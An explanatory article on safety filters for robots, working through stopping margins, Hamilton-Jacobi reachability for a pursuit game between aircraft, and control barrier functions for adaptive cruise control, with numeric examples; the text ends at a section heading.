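# Safe reinforcement learning and safe low-level control for robots

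## What counts as safe for a robot, and what a safety filter does

Safe control is the part of robotics that aims to keep a machine out of harm at the level of single motor commands, such as how hard to brake, how fast to turn a joint, or how much torque to apply at a knee. In the neighboring field of safe reinforcement learning, a robot learns a task by trial and error, and its designers limit the damage it may do during or after training.

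The need for both has grown as robot controllers have become harder to check. An engineer can go through every motion of an arm that spray-paints car doors, but nobody can do that for a neural network with several billion parameters that has to tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Testing helps, but even a high success rate can leave many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that moves as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

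### From an instruction to a motor command

The software in many recent humanoids has three layers, called System 2, System 1 and System 0 from top to bottom. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe this in *HomeBody* as a common approach. In Figure's humanoid, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, System 2 interprets the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". System 1 turns camera images, touch and joint readings into target positions for all the joints 200 times a second. System 0 handles balance and contact and drives the actuators 1,000 times a second.

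The middle layer is often a vision-language-action model, or VLA model: a neural network that takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the robot's own joint readings, and puts out motions as numbers. Developers start from a model that already handles images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Google announced the first, RT-2, in July 2023, as Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) write such a model as a probability distribution over actions,

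$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = [a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}], \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, $q_t$ for the joint readings and $A_t$ for a chunk of the next $H$ actions. Chunks help because these networks may compute only a few times a second, while the robot needs new targets tens of times a second. They also mean that, partway through a chunk, the robot is moving on a picture of the room that is slightly out of date.

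In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a separate reasoning model plans tasks that last several minutes and coordinates with a vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry out the steps (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Huh and colleagues used no VLA model and instead had a vision-language model call ready-made skills, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

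These differences matter less for safe control than one might expect. The task policy is whatever produces the motion for the task, however many networks it contains, and the problem is what to put between it and the motors. Google DeepMind recommends using its smaller model, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), with low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, with safety mechanisms in the hardware, and with a reasoning model above it to catch dangers in the meaning of a request.

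### Why the absence of a crash is not enough

A cart rolling toward a wall shows the main difficulty. A robot's state is the set of numbers that describe it and its surroundings at one moment. For the cart, these are its distance $p$ from the wall and its speed $v$ toward it. The command $u$ is an acceleration, positive toward the wall, and the brakes can decelerate the cart by at most 2 m/s². The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes under a given command. The failure set contains every state the cart must never enter, which here are those with $p$ below zero, where the cart has run into the wall.

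Suppose the cart is moving toward the wall at 3 m/s. Full braking stops it in 1.5 seconds, at an average speed of 1.5 m/s, so it needs 2.25 m to stop. If the wall is 2 m away, a crash is already certain, although the cart hasn't hit anything yet. It will reach the wall after one second of full braking, still moving at 1 m/s.

For any braking limit $a$ the same sum gives a stopping distance of $v^2/(2a)$, so the cart can avoid the wall exactly when

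$$p \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Call the difference $h = p - v^2/(2a)$ the margin of a cart that is moving toward the wall. (For a cart that is standing still or backing away, the margin is just $p$.) A positive margin means safe and a negative one unsafe; at 2 m and 3 m/s it is −0.25 m. While the cart rolls forward, the margin changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v\left(1 + \frac{u}{a}\right).$$

Full braking, $u = -a$, makes this rate zero, so a cart that starts with a margin of zero or more can keep that margin until it stops. Every other command makes the rate negative, so no command can raise a negative margin before the cart reaches the wall. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) work through the same system in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* and use the term "inevitable collision states" for states where the margin is negative but the cart has not yet hit the wall.

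The states with $h \ge 0$ form a safe set. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), whose review *The Safety Filter* brings a scattered group of methods under one vocabulary, define a safe set in general as a set $\Omega$ of states that lies wholly outside the failure set and that some controller $\pi$ can keep the robot inside:

$$f(x, \pi(x)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } x \in \Omega,$$

where $f$ gives the next state. Engineers call a set with this second property controlled invariant. Once a particular controller is running and the state can never leave the set, they call the set forward invariant under that controller. The definition trades a question about an endless future for a question about one step: if every step that starts inside also ends inside, no step leads out. Where wind, slipping wheels or modeling errors can push the robot around, the condition has to hold for every disturbance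 within some stated bound.

It is easy to find a safe set but hard to find one large enough to be useful. In a room where nothing else moves, all the positions in which the robot stands still and touches nothing form a safe set, but a robot that stays in that set can never move. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp because they could not ensure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. For the cart, the set above is the largest possible, since the cart will hit the wall from any state outside it.

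How much this matters in practice depends on inertia. In *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, Kim (2026) simulated a disk-shaped robot among ten round obstacles, with a controller that rejected a command only if it predicted that the robot would overlap an obstacle 0.01 or 0.02 seconds later. When commands set the velocity directly, so that the robot could stop instantly, it had no collisions in 100 trials. When commands set the acceleration, as they do for the cart, it collided in 87 to 93 of 100 trials, depending on its top speed. Kim objects that some published demonstrations use models without inertia, such as arms whose joints stop on command, to support claims about robots in general.

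### The three parts of a safety filter

A safety filter checks each command from the task policy and changes or replaces any that would take the robot out of the safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that a wide range of filters consist of a fallback policy, a monitor and a rule for intervening.

The fallback policy is a controller used only to keep the robot safe. For the cart, it brakes as hard as possible. A humanoid can't simply freeze mid-stride, so *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines which states allow an emergency stop to bring the robot to a stable pose without a fall or a forbidden collision.

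The monitor takes the current state and the proposed command and returns a number. A value of zero or more must guarantee that the robot is not in the failure set now and that, after this command, the fallback policy could still keep it out forever. A negative value doesn't prove that the command is unsafe, so a monitor may reject some harmless commands. Some monitors simulate the fallback maneuver while the robot is running, and others evaluate a function that engineers worked out beforehand, such as the safety value function of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability or a control barrier function.

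The intervention rule determines which command the motors receive when the original command fails the monitor's check. Its one requirement is that the filter must send a command that passes the check whenever the fallback's command would pass.

When the cart is 2.5 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, it needs 2.25 m to stop, so its margin is 0.25 m. It gets a new command every 0.1 s. If the task policy commands a steady speed, the cart would be 2.2 m from the wall by the next command, too close to stop in time, so the filter rejects the command. A filter that switches to the fallback brakes fully, which leaves the cart 2.21 m from the wall at 2.8 m/s and keeps the 0.25 m margin. A filter that looks for the nearest acceptable command brakes at only about 0.3 m/s². This disturbs the task less but uses up nearly the whole margin, so the next command has to be almost full braking.

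Switching makes the robot's motion jerky near the edge of the safe set. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Data-Driven Safety Filters* with a simulated pendulum, whose motor torque chatters as the filter turns on and off.

Hsu and colleagues use the three definitions to prove a general theorem. If the fallback's command passes the monitor at the start, the robot never enters the failure set, whatever the task policy does. The proof is by induction. The filter sends only commands that leave the fallback usable at the next cycle, so an acceptable command will exist then too. The filter only has to keep the fallback maneuver available, and the robot may never carry it out.

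### Safety apart from the task

The main attraction of the approach is that its safety guarantee holds whatever the task policy does. Engineers can design the filter without knowing the task, and they can replace the task policy without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues stress that checking the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex. For a VLA model that its developers keep retraining, such a filter seems to be the only likely source of a proof.

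Hsu and colleagues show that if a safety filter uses the largest safe set and overrides only commands that would take the robot outside it, the best task policy used with that filter performs as well as the best controller designed for task and safety together. For most real robots, though, nobody can compute the largest safe set, so actual filters restrict movement more than safety requires.

The result also applies only to the best task policy *for the filtered robot*, and a VLA model that learned from demonstrations without a filter is not that policy. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes how the task can fail as a result. The filter's corrections move the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered, where the model's actions become unreliable. So the separation protects the safety proof much better than it protects the task. Hobbs and colleagues, though enthusiastic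 about filters, do not regard them as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

### What a guarantee covers

A guarantee in this field is a theorem, and it carries over to the real robot only if its assumptions do. Four of them need checking, and for the cart at 3 m/s it is possible to put rough numbers on what goes wrong:

- The model has to be right. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and the dynamics leave this out, the cart rolls another 0.6 m before it begins to slow.
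- The sensing has to be right. If the speed sensor reads 2.8 m/s, the filter allows for a stopping distance of 1.96 m instead of 2.25 m.
- The actuator limits have to be right. Worn brakes that deliver 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 need 3 m.
- The failure set has to be right. A filter that keeps the cart off the wall does nothing for a person standing in front of the wall, unless someone has included that person in the failure set.

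Designers can allow for some error by planning for the worst case within a bound, or they can accept a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. The bound can also cover missing information. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a robot in an unmapped building, which stays safe if its filter treats only the space it has already seen to be clear as free and always leaves room to stop inside that space. A safety guarantee applies within an operational design domain, the automated-driving industry's term for the stated conditions under which a system has to work. Hsu and colleagues therefore reject the objection that such work aims for an impossible absolute safety.

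A safety filter also depends on conditions whose failure is harder to see. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the robot can perform, and a fallback for when the filter's own optimization fails. Kim objects to theorems that assume a safe controller exists and then conclude that the robot is safe. Kim notes that under this assumption, a cart that is already at the wall and moving toward it at the speed of light counts as safe.

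Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person entering the operating area, but says in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The alternative to a filter is to train the task policy itself to be safe, either by penalizing harmful behavior or, in constrained reinforcement learning, by keeping the expected total cost under a limit. Such a policy can avoid danger early, whereas a filter intervenes only at the edge of what is safe. But an expected cost is an average, so limiting it cannot guarantee that any single action is safe. Kim calls policies that learn from penalties "safety-informed" rather than safe. The two approaches can also be combined, so that a filter protects the robot and its surroundings while the task policy learns by trial and error.

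## Two aircraft in the same airspace: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

One line of algebra gave the cart's largest safe set, because the wall doesn't move and full braking is always the best response. The problem is harder for two aircraft at the same altitude. Whether one is safe depends on the other's position and heading and on what its pilot does next, and the best escape may be a hard turn to the left or to the right. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, computes the largest safe set in cases like this.

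In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) formulated the method in a way that later work still builds on, and tested it on a pursuit game between two identical vehicles.

### The game

Both vehicles move in a plane at the same constant speed and can only steer. The evader tries to keep its distance, and the pursuer tries to come within a collision radius. Airline pilots don't behave like the pursuer, but if the evader can escape a pilot who is trying to hit it, it can also escape one who is confused.

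It takes six numbers to describe the two vehicles separately: two coordinates and a heading for each. A collision depends only on where they are relative to each other, though, so three numbers will do. Put the evader at the origin, facing along the first axis. Then $x_1$ is how far ahead the pursuer is, $x_2$ is how far to the left, and $x_3$ is the difference between the two headings. These change at the rates

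$$\dot x_1 = -v + v\cos x_3 + \omega_e x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = v \sin x_3 - \omega_e x_1, \qquad \dot x_3 = \omega_p - \omega_e,$$

where $v$ is the speed and $\omega_e$ and $\omega_p$ are the turn rates of the evader and the pursuer. The evader's turn rate appears in all three because, when it turns, the whole picture rotates around it.

*Demonstrating Numerical Convergence to the Analytic Solution of some Backwards Reachable Sets* (Mitchell, 2004) uses a speed of 5, turn rates between −1 and 1 radian per unit of time, and a collision radius of 5, all in arbitrary units. At the maximum turn rate, each vehicle therefore flies a circle whose radius equals the collision radius. The failure set contains every state in which the vehicles are less than 5 apart, whatever their headings, so it is a cylinder in the three-dimensional state space.

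### The lowest margin still to come

The computation starts from a function $l(x)$ that measures how far the state is from the failure set at this moment. Here it is the signed distance

$$l(x) = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2} - 5,$$

which is positive while the vehicles are apart and negative once they have collided. As with the cart, a positive margin now doesn't mean much by itself. The safety value function $V$ is the lowest margin the evader will meet between now and some final time $T$, if it steers as well as possible and the pursuer does its worst. In the notation of Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, simplified a little,

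$$V(x,t) = \min_{\delta}\; \max_{u(\cdot)}\; \min_{s \in [t,T]} l\big(x(s)\big).$$

Here $u(\cdot)$ is the evader's sequence of turns from time $t$ to $T$, and $\delta$ is the pursuer's strategy, a rule for responding to those turns. The pursuer may react to the evader's current turn but cannot foresee later ones. *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (Mitchell, 2020) explains that seeing the current turn gives the pursuer no advantage in this game, because neither vehicle's best turn depends on how the other is turning at that moment.

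If $V$ is positive, the evader can stay clear until $T$, and if it is negative, the pursuer can force a collision. The states where $V$ is zero or less make up the backward reachable set, so named because the computation starts from the failure set and works backward to the states that lead into it.

The cart's margin from the previous section, $h = p - v^2/(2a)$, is a safety value function. For the cart, $l$ is the distance $p$ to the wall, and $h$ is the smallest value $l$ reaches under full braking.

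### From one short step to an equation

Nobody can try out every possible future, so the method looks one short time step $\Delta$ ahead. The lowest margin from now on is either the margin now or the lowest margin after the next step, whichever is smaller:

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\Big\{\, l(x),\; \max_{u}\min_{d}\; V\big(x + f(x,u,d)\,\Delta,\; t+\Delta\big) \Big\}.$$

In this formula $u$ is a single command, here the evader's turn rate, and $d$ is a single disturbance, here the pursuer's. The function $f$ gives the rates of change of the state, which are the three expressions above. Letting $\Delta$ shrink to zero turns this into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which Li (2021), in *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis*, writes for avoidance in essentially this form:

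$$\min\Big\{\, l(x) - V(x,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x).$$

The term $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which $V$ changes with time at a fixed state. The gradient $\nabla V$ contains the slope of $V$ along each state variable, and its product with $f$ is the rate at which $V$ changes because the state is moving. The condition on the right sets the lowest margin to come equal to the current margin when no time is left.

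Neither expression inside the braces is ever negative, and at least one is zero at every state. When the first is zero, the worst moment is now, and when the second is zero, the worst moment is still to come and $V$ stays constant as long as both sides play perfectly.

Without the first expression, $V$ would give only the margin at time $T$, so an aircraft that flew through the other one and was clear of it by time $T$ would count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues prevented this in an equivalent way, by letting the pursuer freeze the game at any moment, including the moment of collision.

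The cart's margin $h$ solves the equation. Under the best command, full braking, $h$ stays constant, so the second expression is zero.

For the aircraft, the only part of $\nabla V \cdot f$ that the evader controls is

$$\omega_e \left( \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_1} x_2 - \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_2} x_1 - \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_3} \right).$$

To maximize this, the evader turns left at the full rate when the bracket is positive and right at the full rate when it is negative. Once a computer has $V$, it can get the best avoiding command from the slopes of $V$ without further search.

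### The unsafe region

The computer solves for $V$ on a grid, working backward from time $T$, where it sets $V$ equal to $l$ at every grid point. At each small step back in time, it estimates the slopes of $V$ at each point from the neighboring values, finds the best command and the worst disturbance, and updates $V$. In the game with speed 5, the unsafe region stops growing after about 2.6 units of time, which is less than the pursuer needs to fly half a circle. A pursuer that cannot force a collision within that time can never force one.

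In the 2020 version of the game, which has a speed of 1, the same turn limits and a collision radius of 0.5, the region reaches about 2.9 units ahead of the evader when the two vehicles meet head-on, almost six times the collision radius. When both have the same heading, the region is no larger than the collision disk, because the evader can copy every turn the pursuer makes and so keep the distance constant. With all headings plotted together, the region is a cylinder with a twisted bulge at the front that ends in a sharp ridge, where turning left and turning right are equally good.

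Ridges like this are difficult for the numerical method because $V$ has a kink there and no well-defined slope. Mitchell compared the computed region with about 240,000 points from an exact solution that Merz derived for this game in 1972. The maximum error was more than two grid cells with a simple scheme and about one cell with a more accurate scheme, whose average error was below 3% of a cell. These errors can make the computed safe set too large or too small, so it may include a few unsafe states.

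Mitchell and colleagues also tried the method on real traffic. They took about 1,600 cases from the control center responsible for northern California and Nevada and treated each pair of aircraft as two games, with pursuer and evader swapped. They counted two aircraft as colliding if they came within five nautical miles of each other, the separation that controllers have to maintain. They had solved the games in advance for a range of speeds and turn rates, so each check only required looking up whether one aircraft was inside the other's region. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

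Three is surprisingly few for a method that assumes the other pilot wants a collision. But the test only covered detection on recorded flights, and the method did not control any aircraft. An air traffic controller resolved one of the conflicts, between a flight arriving in San Francisco and another bound for Los Angeles, by ordering the first to descend. The model leaves out altitude, so it can't represent that maneuver.

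### A filter that waits until the last moment

The value function supplies both parts that a safety filter needs: $V$ serves as the monitor, and the best avoiding command serves as the fallback. The filter sends

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(x) > \varepsilon, \\[4pt] \arg\max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $u_{\text{task}}$ is the task policy's command, $\varepsilon$ is a small buffer, and $V$ no longer depends on time because the computation ran until it settled. With $\varepsilon$ at zero, engineers call this the least restrictive filter, since it leaves the task policy alone until the last moment at which an escape still exists.

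A real filter needs the buffer to cover grid errors and the time between commands. A cart that moves at 3 m/s and speeds up at 2 m/s² loses about 0.6 m of margin in a tenth of a second, so a filter that checks only the current state ten times a second has to step in while at least that much margin remains. Wabersich and colleagues give a theorem that, for systems without disturbances, the states with $V \ge \varepsilon$ form a safe set for every $\varepsilon \ge 0$, so a larger buffer leaves less room to move but keeps the guarantee. For their pendulum they used a buffer of 0.02 and a grid of 101 by 201 points, and the computation took about a minute on a laptop. The resulting safe set was larger than those from a simpler switching filter and a control barrier function. The motor torque chattered less than with the switching filter, but only the control barrier function eliminated the chatter.

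The reachability filter is still somewhat rough because its avoiding command is nearly always at an actuator limit. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reduce this roughness in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* by using the value function to compute all the commands that keep the robot safe, instead of only the best one. Their filters then pick a safe command close to the task policy's command.

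What makes reachability attractive is how little an engineer has to guess. The inputs are the dynamics, the actuator limits, a bound on the disturbance and the failure set, and the result is the largest safe set there is for them. Nonlinear dynamics and weak brakes don't require special treatment. The "pursuer" can just as well be a gust of wind or an error in the model. By comparison, the safe set of a control barrier function typically lies inside the one from reachability, as Li points out, and somebody has to come up with the barrier function first. (One way to get one is to start from a value function.)

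A negative value means that no controller can guarantee safety from that state against the assumed disturbance. If a robot keeps reaching such states during normal work, better software for last-moment intervention won't help, and its designers need to slow it down or give it stronger brakes.

The worst case can be too pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues note that the method lets an uncertain quantity change arbitrarily from moment to moment, although many uncertain quantities, such as the weight of an unknown payload, stay constant. André Platzer later found a circular step in the 2005 proof. According to Mitchell, the version of the argument in a 2002 thesis works, with a slightly weaker claim.

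### What the grid costs

The real trouble is the size of the grid. With 101 points along each dimension and eight bytes per value, a single copy of $V$ takes up the following space:

| Numbers in the state | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pendulum | about 10,000 | 82 kilobytes |
| 3 | two aircraft, relative coordinates | about 1 million | 8 megabytes |
| 6 | two aircraft, separate coordinates | about $10^{12}$ | 8.5 terabytes |
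| 14 | arm with seven joints | about $10^{28}$ | out of the question |

The second and third rows describe the same game, so switching to relative coordinates reduces memory use by a factor of a million. Running time grows even faster than memory, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. Halving the spacing in three dimensions requires eight times as many points and twice as many steps. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three dimensions and found four or five slow but feasible.

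A third aircraft brings the relative coordinates back up to six numbers. Mitchell warns that checking the aircraft two at a time instead can miss danger, because two pursuers may be able to trap an evader that could escape from either of them alone.

Another way to remove a dimension is to drop the heading from the state and let the pursuer choose whichever heading is worst for the evader. This errs on the safe side, but the evader must then treat an aircraft flying ahead of it in the same direction as if it were approaching head-on.

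### Splitting the system, and the corners that leak

Many systems consist of parts that influence one another only weakly. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has a state of six numbers: horizontal position and speed, vertical position and speed, tilt and rate of tilt. Its horizontal and vertical motion both depend on the tilt, but not on each other. Engineers can therefore solve two problems with four numbers each, including the tilt and its rate in both, and combine the two value functions. At 101 points per dimension, this takes about 200 million points instead of $10^{12}$. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) similarly splits a chase between two drones into horizontal and vertical parts.

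The combined value function can be wrong because each part is solved as if the full control input were available to it. Suppose a robot can brake at up to 2 m/s² in total, in any direction, and is heading diagonally into the corner of a room, at 3 m/s toward each of two walls that are both 2.5 m away. It could stop for either wall alone in 2.25 m, with 0.25 m to spare, but it cannot brake fully in both directions at once. An equal split gives 1.41 m/s² for each wall and a stopping distance of 3.18 m, and any other split leaves less braking for one of the walls, so the robot will hit at least one. The combined value function is positive in this state even though the true one is negative.

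Researchers call such errors leaking corners. When a robot has to avoid several dangers at once, as here, the split computation marks some states as safe even though failure is unavoidable from them. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations*, by He, Mariappan and colleagues, presented a fix in December 2025. It works because the parts conflict over the controls only where both are in similar danger. If one wall is much more urgent than the other, the robot can deal with that one. The algorithm finds states where the two value functions are close, recomputes their values in the full state space, and keeps spreading to neighboring points until the values stop changing.

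They tested this on the drone with a six-number state, using a coarse grid of 21 points per dimension, about 86 million in all. After a single time step of 0.02 seconds, the split computation had wrong values at 3.89 million points. After the repair, all values matched the direct computation. The repair took 47 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for the split computation. Computing 0.1 seconds back in time took more than four minutes in total, and most robots need far longer than 0.1 seconds to stop.

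### A neural network in place of the grid

DeepReach (Bansal and Tomlin, 2021) replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and estimates $V$. The training algorithm samples states and times, measures how much the network's output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. It needs no examples of correct values. The memory required depends on how complicated $V$ is, not on the number of grid points.

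Borquez and colleagues used DeepReach for a simulated rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing pad within one second. (When the goal is to reach a target, the command and the disturbance swap roles in the equation.) Their network had three hidden layers of 512 units, or about half a million parameters, whereas a grid would need $10^{12}$ values. Training took about two hours on one graphics card.

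The theorem's guarantee no longer holds for the network's approximation. Even if the network violates the equation only slightly on average, its error in $V$ can be large at a particular state. The avoiding command also depends on the slopes of $V$, which can be wrong even where the value is nearly right. Borquez and colleagues therefore tested the trained network on samples to get an error bound that holds with high confidence. A similar statistical check appears later, with the quadrotor that learns its own dynamics. Reinforcement learning is another way to learn value functions, and a later section describes its use on a four-legged robot.

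### How large the systems have become

Six dimensions were still hard for grids at the end of 2025, when He and colleagues described their drone as a previously intractable case. Splitting has gone somewhat further, and Li mentions a quadrotor model with ten dimensions. Much larger figures come from easier problems. Mitchell cites a 2019 analysis of a system with a billion dimensions, but it had linear dynamics and no inputs, so there was neither a controller nor an opponent. Mitchell's example with an opponent has twelve dimensions and is also linear.

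In 2026, Hirsch and colleagues also showed that the same equation can cover more tasks if only its condition at the final time is changed. One such task is to reach a goal without hitting anything or, if that isn't possible, to stay clear of obstacles until time runs out. The value functions still have to be computed on a grid or approximated, and a humanoid with thirty joints has at least sixty state variables, which is too many for a grid.

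## A car that keeps its distance: control barrier functions

A control barrier function, or CBF, needs no grid. An engineer writes down a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside a proposed safe set and negative outside it, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall. To check a command, the filter needs only the value and slope of $h$ at the current state, so the method can run on robots with dozens of state variables. The hard part is finding an $h$ for which a permitted command always exists, and most of the mistakes happen at this step.

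The standard example for control barrier functions is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and slows down behind slower traffic. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada used this example in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2014) to present the method in nearly its current form. Ames, Xu and colleagues added much of the theory in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

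### A limit on how fast the margin may shrink

The state consists of the car's speed $v$ and its gap $D$ to the car ahead, which drives at a constant speed $v_0$. The command $u$ is an acceleration. Leaving out air drag, the dynamics are

$$\dot D = v_0 - v, \qquad \dot v = u.$$

An old rule for drivers says that the gap in meters should be at least half the speedometer reading in kilometers per hour. With $v$ in meters per second this becomes $D \ge 1.8v$, so the natural margin is

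$$h = D - 1.8v, \qquad \dot h = v_0 - v - 1.8u.$$

Braking raises $h$ at once, because a slower car needs a smaller gap. The failure set contains every state with $h$ below zero. In most of those states the car hasn't hit anything, but it is closer than the rule allows.

Earlier barrier methods often required that $h$ never decrease. That is safe but far too strict, since a car 200 m behind another could never close up. Ames and colleagues relaxed the requirement to

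$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, for example $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a positive constant $\gamma$. Far from the edge of the set $h$ may fall quickly, close to the edge only slowly, and on the edge not at all. (The 2014 version used a function that grows to infinity at the edge. Later work mostly uses the version here, from 2016, which in the cruise control simulations also gave smoother commands.)

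A function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state with $h \ge 0$, at least one command that the actuators can deliver meets this condition:

$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

where $U$ is the set of available commands. The theorem then says that any controller that always meets the condition, and whose commands don't jump as the state changes, keeps the system in the safe set forever. (It also needs the slope of $h$ to be nonzero on the edge.) For $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ the reason is easy to see. The margin can fall no faster than exponential decay, so

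$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t},$$

and the right-hand side never becomes negative.

Ames and colleagues also proved a converse, that if a system stays inside a closed and bounded set, then some $\alpha$ exists for which the inequality holds throughout that set. The condition therefore excludes nothing that is safe. It also brings the system back toward the set after a disturbance, provided the actuators are strong enough. For example, if a gust pushes $h$ down to −1, then with $\alpha(h) = h$ the condition requires $h$ to rise at a rate of at least 1.

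### The nearest permitted command

To turn the condition into a filter, the engineer looks for the permitted command closest to the one from the task policy:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u}\,(u - u_{\text{task}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v_0 - v - 1.8u \ge -\alpha(h).$$

This is a quadratic program, or QP, because it minimizes a squared distance under a linear constraint. The constraint is linear whenever the command enters the dynamics linearly, as motor torques do in most robot models. Computers can solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues report that QP controllers ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

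Take a car at 20 m/s that is 40 m behind another at 14 m/s. Its margin is $40 - 36 = 4$ m. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the constraint becomes

$$u \le \frac{14 - 20 + 4}{1.8} = -1.11 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

If the task policy would hold the car's speed or accelerate, the filter brakes at 1.11 m/s² instead. If the task policy is already braking harder than that, the filter changes nothing. If a driver keeps pressing the accelerator, the filter's braking rises to about 1.7 m/s² within a second and then fades, and the car ends up at 14 m/s with a gap of 25.2 m. This filter brakes early and gently, whereas the reachability filter brakes fully at the last moment.

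The original cruise controller handled the driving task within its QP rather than in a separate task policy. A second condition in the QP pulled the speed toward the driver's setting, and a slack variable let the controller violate this condition for a penalty. The gap condition had no slack, so whenever the two conflicted, the controller departed from the set speed to keep the gap.

### A barrier that the brakes cannot keep

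Now suppose the same car has a gap of only 36 m, perhaps because another car has just merged in front of it. Then $h = 0$, so the state still counts as safe, but the constraint requires braking of at least $6/1.8 = 3.33$ m/s². Ames and colleagues limited braking to 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s², for passenger comfort. No command satisfies both conditions, so the QP has no solution.

The function $D - 1.8v$ is therefore not a control barrier function for this car. Kim would call it a candidate, because its positive region avoids the failure set but nobody has shown that a permitted command always exists. It becomes a valid barrier only once someone has shown this for the real actuator limits.

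Ames and colleagues were open about this in 2014. They verified $D - 1.8v$ for unlimited wheel force, and in their simulation the car then exceeded the 0.3 g limit both when speeding up and when braking. Their repair was to subtract the margin that the car will still lose while braking as hard as it may. If $a$ is the braking limit, then under full braking

$$\dot h = 1.8a - (v - v_0).$$

With $a = 2.94$ m/s², this is negative only while the car is closing in at more than 5.3 m/s. Above that closing speed, $h$ keeps falling until the brakes have brought the closing speed down to 5.3 m/s, and the total loss is

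$$\frac{(v - v_0 - 1.8a)^2}{2a}.$$

At a closing speed of 6 m/s the loss is about 0.08 m, which is nothing on a road. At 15 m/s it is about 16 m. The function

$$h_F = D - 1.8v - \frac{\max(0,\; v - v_0 - 1.8a)^2}{2a}$$

is a valid barrier, because full braking never lowers it, just as full braking never lowered the cart's margin.

This is the constant-speed case of a formula from the 2016 paper. The 2014 repair was simpler and more cautious, subtracting $(v - v_0)^2/(2a)$. It reserves the gap that belongs to the car's current speed for the whole maneuver, although the required gap shrinks as the car slows down. The 2016 formula also covers a lead car that may brake. Behind a car at 14 m/s, the gaps come out as follows:

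| Rule | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Gap needed at 29 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speedometer | 36.0 m | 52.2 m |
| Repaired, lead car holds its speed | 36.1 m | 68.2 m |
| Simpler repair from 2014 | 42.1 m | 90.4 m |
| Repaired, lead car may also brake at 0.3 g | 39.4 m | 114.4 m |

The last row matters most on a real road, because a proof that the brakes are strong enough is of little use if it depends on the driver in front never braking.

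The same idea can keep a car in its lane. Ames and colleagues limited the car's drift to 0.9 m from the center of the lane and its sideways acceleration to 0.3 g. Their barrier is the remaining distance to the 0.9 m limit minus the distance needed to stop the drift, which is the cart's formula with the drift limit in place of the wall.

### How steep to make α

The choice of $\alpha$ decides when the filter steps in. Let the car hold 20 m/s behind the one at 14 m/s, and use the original margin $D - 1.8v$:

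| $\alpha(h)$ | Margin at which braking starts | Hardest braking required |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 6 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| $5h$ | 1.2 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| $20h$ | 0.3 m | 3.0 m/s² |

A steep $\alpha$ lets the task policy run unmodified for longer but requires harder braking, and in the last row the required braking exceeds what the car can deliver. A shallow $\alpha$ requires little braking but slows the car long before necessary. With an unproven barrier, tuning $\alpha$ can hide the problem in ordinary driving but doesn't remove it, because a car that merges at 36 m creates the same infeasible state for every $\alpha$. The repaired barrier always permits full braking, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ affects only comfort and following distance.

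### Robots with inertia: barriers on position

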